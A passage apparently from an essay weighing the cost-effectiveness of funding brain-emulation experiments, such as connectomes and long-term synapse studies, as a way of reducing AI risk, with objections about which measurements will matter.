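So $100 million would reduce the risk by three in a million. Across eight billion people, that is equivalent to saving 24,000 lives at about $4,200 each. This would be cheap by most standards, but the author compares it with what the same money could do if spent on other ways of reducing the risk from AI. On that basis, $10 million might be a reasonable investment, but $1 billion clearly wouldn't be, because the field couldn't absorb that much money quickly.

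Each of these inputs is a guess, and the nine-day figure is the most open to challenge. If the delay after AGI comes from waiting for biological processes, then experiments finished before AGI should keep their value. An AI could design a better six-month study of how synapses change, but it couldn't get the results in less than six months. If early experiments saved six months instead of nine days, the benefit would be more than twenty times as large.

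The author replies that nobody yet knows which measurements an emulation will need. A mouse connectome finished in 2032 might be useless if it lacked a molecular label that later proved essential, and AGI would then have to start again. This is a strong objection to scanning a large brain early. It applies less to long recordings of living animals, or to experiments that follow synapses for months and keep the tissue for later analysis. It hardly applies to the work on worms, flies and fish that Zanichelli's team recommend, since that work is meant to find out which measurements matter.
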